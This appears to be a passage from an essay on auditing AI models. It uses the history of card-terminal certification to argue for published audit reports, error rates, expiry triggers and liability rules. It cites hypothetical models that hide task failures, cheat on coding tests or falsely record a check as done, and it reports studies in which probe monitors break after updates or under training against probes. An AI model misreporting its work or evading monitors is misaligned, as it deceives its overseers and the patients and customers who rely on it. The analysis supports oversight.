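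Most customers are more like the shoppers who used the card terminals. A hospital can't tell whether an interpretability report is any good, and a person harmed by someone else's use of a model never chose an auditor. Even a bank may need years of experience to tell a good auditor from a lucky one, since serious failures are rare and the models keep changing. Anderson and Fuloria allow that some future applications may justify a more centralised approach, such as smart electricity meters, because 100,000 of them misbehaving at once could disturb the power grid. The case for centralisation is at least as strong for a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users.

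Their objection is strongest against a licence that makes all auditors look alike, whereas publishing the results of a blind test would show how they differ. If one auditor finds 18 of 20 planted behaviours and another finds 14, a buyer who bears the losses can insist on the better one even though both passed. Governments could run the test for several years before making accreditation compulsory, and see whether buyers choose the auditors with better scores.

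## What a report discloses, when it lapses and who bears the loss

Buyers can favour the better auditors only if they can see what each auditor examined and left out. In the 2000s, the public could see neither for the devices that protected bank cards in British shops.

### Evaluated but not certified

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models of card payment terminal (also called a PIN entry device) in Britain, which they had bought online for under $20 each. Both protected the bank's secret keys fairly well, but the card details and the PIN travelled unencrypted between the card and the terminal, where the researchers could tap them with a paperclip or a needle. A criminal could then make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that still accepted magnetic strips. The researchers repeated the attack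 for the BBC in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's PIN.

Both models had passed Visa's approval scheme, which required that a device detect such a tap, or that planting one take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. One of them, the Ingenico i3300, had also passed an evaluation for APACS, the banks' trade association, which called such devices "Common Criteria evaluated".

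That phrase meant less than it seemed to, because anyone can hire a laboratory to evaluate a product by the published criteria. The British scheme disclaimed responsibility because no certification body had checked the laboratory's work. It told the researchers that certified products must have public reports, and that it would object if someone falsely called a device "certified" but not if they called it "evaluated".

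The disclaimer is fair, because a certification body can't answer for work it never saw. But few shoppers could have known the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". Drimer and colleagues point out that the official list of certified products was titled "List of evaluated products". According to Murdoch and colleagues, some vendors called their devices certified. Even Patel, a former evaluator, describes the device as certified.

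APACS refused to name the laboratories or release the evaluation report. It said the reports were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would weaken the devices by revealing how their security features worked. It wrote that "the evaluation process did not fail", because the devices had passed at the level of attack stated in the criteria. APACS left them in use, arguing that this kind of tampering was hard to do on a large scale and that criminals had simpler methods.

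Some of this was reasonable, since Common Criteria laboratories also keep their technical reports confidential, and the researchers themselves doubted that any cheap, compact device could meet the requirements. But neither point justifies withholding the laboratory's name or a list of the attacks the evaluators had tried. Without those, nobody outside the industry could check whether the process had failed.

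Secrecy made more sense when the buyer of an evaluation was also the one who relied on it. In Ware's 1970 proposal, the head of one agency was responsible for both the computer system and its inspection, so the agency could keep the report to itself. In a card payment, the banks approve the device, the shop buys it and the customer may lose the money. A company that asks other people to rely on an audit should therefore tell them the audit's limits. Ross Anderson wanted more than this, according to Electronic Payments International. Where the public has no choice but to rely on a system, he said, "we need honest security evaluations that are published and subjected to peer review".

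### What a public interpretability report should contain

A hospital that relies on an interpretability audit should be able to find at least the following in the public report:

- The scope statement, including the exclusions and who asked for them.
- The access the auditor had, and any requests that the developer refused or granted too late to be useful.
- Each search procedure's detection rate and false-alarm rate, how many planted-behaviour and sound models the auditor used to measure them, and who built those models.
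- Every search the auditor planned, including those that found nothing, gave no clear answer or never took place.
- The changes the developer requested to the draft, and which ones the auditor accepted.
- Who paid for the audit and how much, any free computing the auditor received, and any other business between the auditor and the developer.
- The changes to the model or its surroundings that would make the findings out of date.

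Inconclusive results can greatly change an audit's estimate. In the invented audit of a coding model described earlier, the engineers confirmed none of the flagged runs, which suggested a cheating rate below 1 in 5,000. Suppose instead that they couldn't agree about 12 of the runs. If all 12 were real, and the procedure caught 75% of cases, the best estimate of the cheating rate would be 12 / 0.75 = 16 in 20,000, or 1 in 1,250. Someone who read only that the auditors had confirmed no cases wouldn't know that the rate could be four times the stated limit.

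An auditor could register its plan before starting, to keep searches with awkward results from being left out of the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, the measures and the criteria for success in advance, as some scientists do before an experiment. The auditor could still follow up surprises, but would have to label that work as an addition to the plan. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without good reason.

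Developers need a chance to correct mistakes in a draft, since an auditor may misunderstand how an internal system works. But suppose the draft says "the model hid failures in 3 of 50 tasks" and the final version says "the model's reporting was largely reliable". Both could be true, but someone who reads only the final version would not know what had changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors document the company's responses and include them in the final record where appropriate. Publishing a short log of requested changes would discourage edits that only make a finding vaguer.

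Few customers will read all of this. Patel notes that Common Criteria evaluators learn where their testing was thorough and where it was thin, but that buyers learn from the certificate only that the product passed. He suggests publishing more of this information in machine-readable form, though he isn't sure buyers would use it. An AI auditor could at least put the behaviours, the rates and the exclusions on the first page, in the same order every time. A hospital's adviser could then compare two models without reading either report in full.

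### What the developer may keep back

APACS's concern about helping attackers also applies to AI. A full report may contain prompts that make a model give dangerous answers, or explain how to bypass its safeguards. In fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and their answers can be hazardous. Publishing the report would also reveal the auditor's secret prompts.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose several versions of each report. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, and the auditor would attest that any summary the company published was fair. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes about redactions.

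This division is sensible, but the public summary leaves out too much. One example conclusion is that the auditors agree with the company that its models currently pose a low risk. A reader who knows the scope and the assurance level still can't tell how often the auditor's methods miss a fault. Publishing detection and false-alarm rates gives attackers little help, so the summary should include them.

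In general, the developer should be able to remove details that would help someone attack or copy the model, but not those a reader needs to judge the findings. For example, it could delete the wording of a prompt but not the number of prompts. It could also delete the design of an internal monitoring system, but not the fact that the auditor never tested it. The report should mark each deletion and give the reason for it. If a finding would be dangerous to publish before the developer fixes the problem, the report could state that the auditor has withheld one serious finding for up to 90 days.

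### Patches and the certified version

Even a complete report describes a model only as it was on particular dates. Computer security has long had this problem, because a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, Patel explains, customers can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Certification schemes have procedures for extending a certificate to minor updates, but these are usually slower than attackers.

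Customers also change the certified configuration themselves. An administrator might enable an old encryption method for one outdated machine and never switch it off, and nothing warns anyone that the certificate no longer applies. Patel's remedy is a command that lets the administrator check whether a device is still in its evaluated configuration. A model service could do something similar by sending the model's fingerprint and a list of active tools with each answer, but customers would need a way to verify them.

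AI models change in more ways than firewalls do. The developer may retrain a model or compress it to save money. A supplier may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) before selling it to hospitals. A hospital may then connect it to patient records, which gives an otherwise unchanged model new ways to do harm. After any of these changes, some audit findings may no longer hold.

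### Which findings survive retraining

The best evidence on this concerns probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two fairly small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the same probes again. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random example with the property it is meant to detect higher than a random example without it. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

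Compressing the model caused a large drop in probe accuracy in fewer than 4% of cases, while fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Across all updates, probes for personal information had the most large drops, in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Duan recovered most of the lost accuracy by training new probes on the updated models. So the information was usually still there, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it.

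A probe can also become almost useless in practice while its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold so that a probe would wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model. They tested 18 combinations of update and dataset, in two groups of nine. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first group and two of the second, and fell by at least half in one other. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which on a million harmless requests a day would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so testing AUC alone would not have revealed the problem.

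Both problems seem repairable after ordinary updates. Duan restored accuracy by matching the new model's activations to the old ones, and Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in the first group by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. Neither method needed newly labelled examples, but both require someone to know that the model has changed. Repair is harder after a model has been retrained specifically to get past a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a fixed probe stopped working under such training, and that newly fitted probes pointed in a very different direction.

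An interpretability tool can become unreliable when a model is put to a new use, even if the weights stay the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for signals of whether a model recognises that it can answer a question. Both autoencoder features and probes gave inconsistent results on kinds of data different from those the researchers had started with. An auditor who has tested a tool on conversations should therefore test it again before relying on it for an agent that reads medical files.

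These studies tested detectors on open models, so their percentages may not apply to frontier models or to whole audits, but they do suggest how to treat findings after an update. If auditors traced a fault to bad training data, that finding still holds for the old version and is a good lead for checking the new one. If they found an internal signal, it has probably survived modest retraining, but they need to locate it again and remeasure their error rates on planted-behaviour models built from the new version. A search that found nothing is the hardest result to carry over, because retraining may have introduced the fault the auditors were looking for.

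### Expiry dates, triggers and automatic lapse

A fixed expiry date is easy to understand but fits a changing model badly. If a developer updates a model every six weeks, a one-year certificate will span eight updates. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that the audit was meant to exclude, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. An expiry date can also come too late to matter. Murdoch and colleagues note that certificates for PIN entry devices did expire, but probably after the manufacturer had stopped selling the product.

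Defined changes could trigger a new audit instead. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on which changes should count for AI. A developer in a hurry will call most updates minor, so it would be safer to list triggers that leave little to judgement. Any further training would require the auditor to rerun its searches. After compression, a quick check of the detectors might be enough, along with a sample of ordinary tasks because Duan's results cover only probes. A new tool would require tests with that tool switched on. New attacks should also count, even when the model is unchanged, just as Murdoch and colleagues recommend recertifying payment devices when criminals learn to do something new.

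Continuous monitoring is better suited to settings that can change overnight, such as filters and standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues would combine it with reviews after releases and incidents, and a deeper look at governance once or twice a year. But a monitor built on a probe may go wrong after an update, as in Shire and Kim's experiments, so someone has to regularly test it on known examples to check that it still flags the right ones.

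The strictest option is automatic lapse, in which a finding stops counting as current as soon as one of its stated conditions fails. Brundage and colleagues favour a form of automatic lapse. It protects customers from relying on a report about a model that no longer exists, and the developer can't delay the lapse by arguing. But it could recreate the patch problem. If a hospital's contract allows only certified models, and a safety fix cancels the certificate, the hospital has to keep using the version with the known fault.

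A public register could avoid this by marking a model as "audited", "changed since the audit" or "withdrawn". After an urgent fix, the register would mark the old version "withdrawn" and the new one "changed since the audit" for perhaps 30 days while the auditor reran the relevant searches. Contracts and regulations would have to let customers use the changed version during that time. If the developer released another update before the auditor finished, the 30 days should not restart, or a model could remain "changed since the audit" indefinitely.

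### Certificates as a defence against customers

A certificate can also affect who pays after a failure, as it did with the payment devices. British banks told some customers who reported fraud that they must have been careless or dishonest, because someone had used the correct PIN. Murdoch and colleagues write that in disputed cases, banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence for their side but often would not disclose the evaluation reports. Without the reports, the customer's expert couldn't check whether the evaluators had considered the attack in question. One of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banking industry rely on a terminal being "certified".

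Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, which arises when one party can take risks at another's expense. Anderson and Fuloria argue that banks had less reason to secure the system once they could pass on the losses, and point out that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after the banks introduced chip cards. The timing fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because part of the increase came from criminals using copied cards abroad, where many machines still accepted the magnetic strip.

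Moving too much liability onto users can also destroy the market for a certified product. European law presumed that signatures made with certified electronic signature devices were valid. Anderson and Fuloria explain that the owner of such a device in effect accepted unlimited liability for anything that appeared to carry its signature, whether or not the owner had signed it, so hardly anyone bought one.

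An AI developer could use a certificate as the banks did. If a model gave a patient's doctor false information, the developer might argue that independent auditors had found the model honest, so the hospital must have set it up badly. That might be true, but the hospital could answer only if it knew which configuration the auditors had tested and how often their search missed such faults. Courts could reasonably give a certificate no weight against someone who has not had access to the full report, under a confidentiality order if necessary. Even with that access, the certificate should count as evidence only about the version and uses the auditors examined.

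### If an audited model causes harm

Suppose a hospital uses an audited model to check prescriptions. The model skips a check but records it as done, and a patient takes the wrong dose. The patient may seek compensation from the hospital, and the hospital may blame the developer. The hospital has no contract with the auditor, so local law would determine whether it could also recover money from the auditor.

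Making the auditor pay for every fault it missed would probably drive good auditors away. Suppose an audit brings in $500,000, and one audit in 200 precedes a $100 million loss that the auditor has to cover. The expected cost per audit is also $500,000, which leaves nothing to pay for the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less capital than developers, might turn down the riskiest models. They also worry that a developer whose shares have fallen could sue over an honest but damaging report.

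Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour, a rule that would protect auditors and researchers from legal action if they test in good faith, follow established practice and disclose their findings responsibly. It would also stop developers from suspending their accounts. Developers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues also caution against creating a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm that the audit was supposed to cover.

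Published error rates could help determine when an auditor is liable for missing a fault. An auditor that reports a detection rate of 58% has disclosed that its search misses 42% of planted faults, so a missed fault is not in itself a sign of bad work. The auditor should be liable if it claimed to have run searches that it never ran, inflated the rate or left out a result it knew about. This rule would also encourage auditors to be candid, because a modest, accurate claim would be easier to defend in court than a sweeping one.

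Liability of that kind is still a limited deterrent, because a small firm may be unable to pay a penalty large enough to offset a low chance of being caught. The firm could buy professional liability insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to check how the firm works. The threat of losing accreditation would have to provide the remaining deterrence.

Developers also want protection from liability, and California's SB 813 would have given some to developers whose models were certified. Brundage and colleagues think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented. The case is much weaker for hidden behaviours, because the developer would benefit from the auditor's failure to find a fault and so have a reason to prefer an auditor likely to miss it.

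### Insurance and the AIUC-1 standard

An insurer loses money if it trusts a bad audit, so the size of the discount it offers indicates how much it trusts the audit. Suppose one model in ten is faulty, and a faulty model has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected cost of covering a customer is then $10,000 a year. A clean report from an audit as good as AuditBench's best tool, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would lower the estimated chance that the model is faulty to 4.7% and the expected cost to $4,700. An insurer that believed the audit could take up to $5,300 off the premium. If no insurer offers a discount for an audit, customers might ask why, although the insurers may just lack the data to price it.

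In 2026, many insurers have been trying to avoid these risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this could lead to disputed claims. The exclusions may also cause disputes, as the title of *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) suggests by referring to "coming coverage fights".

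Several people who describe this gap are selling something to fill it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks, says insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and Harbor's plan at least gives it a reason to monitor well, since its own money is at risk.

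The most developed link between certification and insurance is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. Its co-founder Rune Kvist argued that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". Certification requires quarterly red teaming, in which testers attack the agent, and annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026). Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, lists five other firms that audit against the standard, including BDO and Grant Thornton.

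Quarterly tests suit a changing product better than an annual certificate. An agent that changes every six weeks would go through about two updates between quarterly tests, compared with about eight between annual ones. But red teaming and reviews of controls examine the agent's behaviour and the company's procedures, so the certificate is not evidence about the model's internals.

The first customers include ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports the company's claim that certification allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific coverage for the first time. That coverage is a real benefit to ElevenLabs, but the claim comes from its own announcement and doesn't show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

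AIUC's roles also create a conflict of interest. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes it as offering certification, auditing and insurance. A company that earns money from each certificate has a reason to issue many of them. The risk of expensive claims from certified agents would counter that incentive only if AIUC paid enough of each claim itself. Suppose that approving a doubtful agent would bring in $50,000 in fees and premiums and create a 5% chance of a $2 million claim. The expected claim is $100,000, so a company that paid all of it would reject the agent. A company that paid only a tenth, with other insurers covering the rest, would expect to pay $10,000 and would profit from approving the agent. AIUC could answer much of this criticism by publishing the share of claims it pays.

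The company also helps fund AVERI, and two of its staff, including co-founder Rajiv Dattani, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. That paper urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require explicit coverage from frontier developers that sell to governments. Clear rules would help hospitals and other customers, but they would also create business for companies that sell AI insurance. The paper predicts that insurers will help most with the everyday risks of using AI systems, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

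For those everyday risks, insurers could supply a record of the losses that certified products later cause, which the security schemes never had. AIUC planned from the start to track where agents go wrong, according to Fortune. If insurers published claim rates for certified and uncertified agents doing similar work, outsiders could check whether certification was associated with fewer losses. They would still have to account for which companies apply, since careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, or less trustworthy ones may be, as with TRUSTe's privacy seal.
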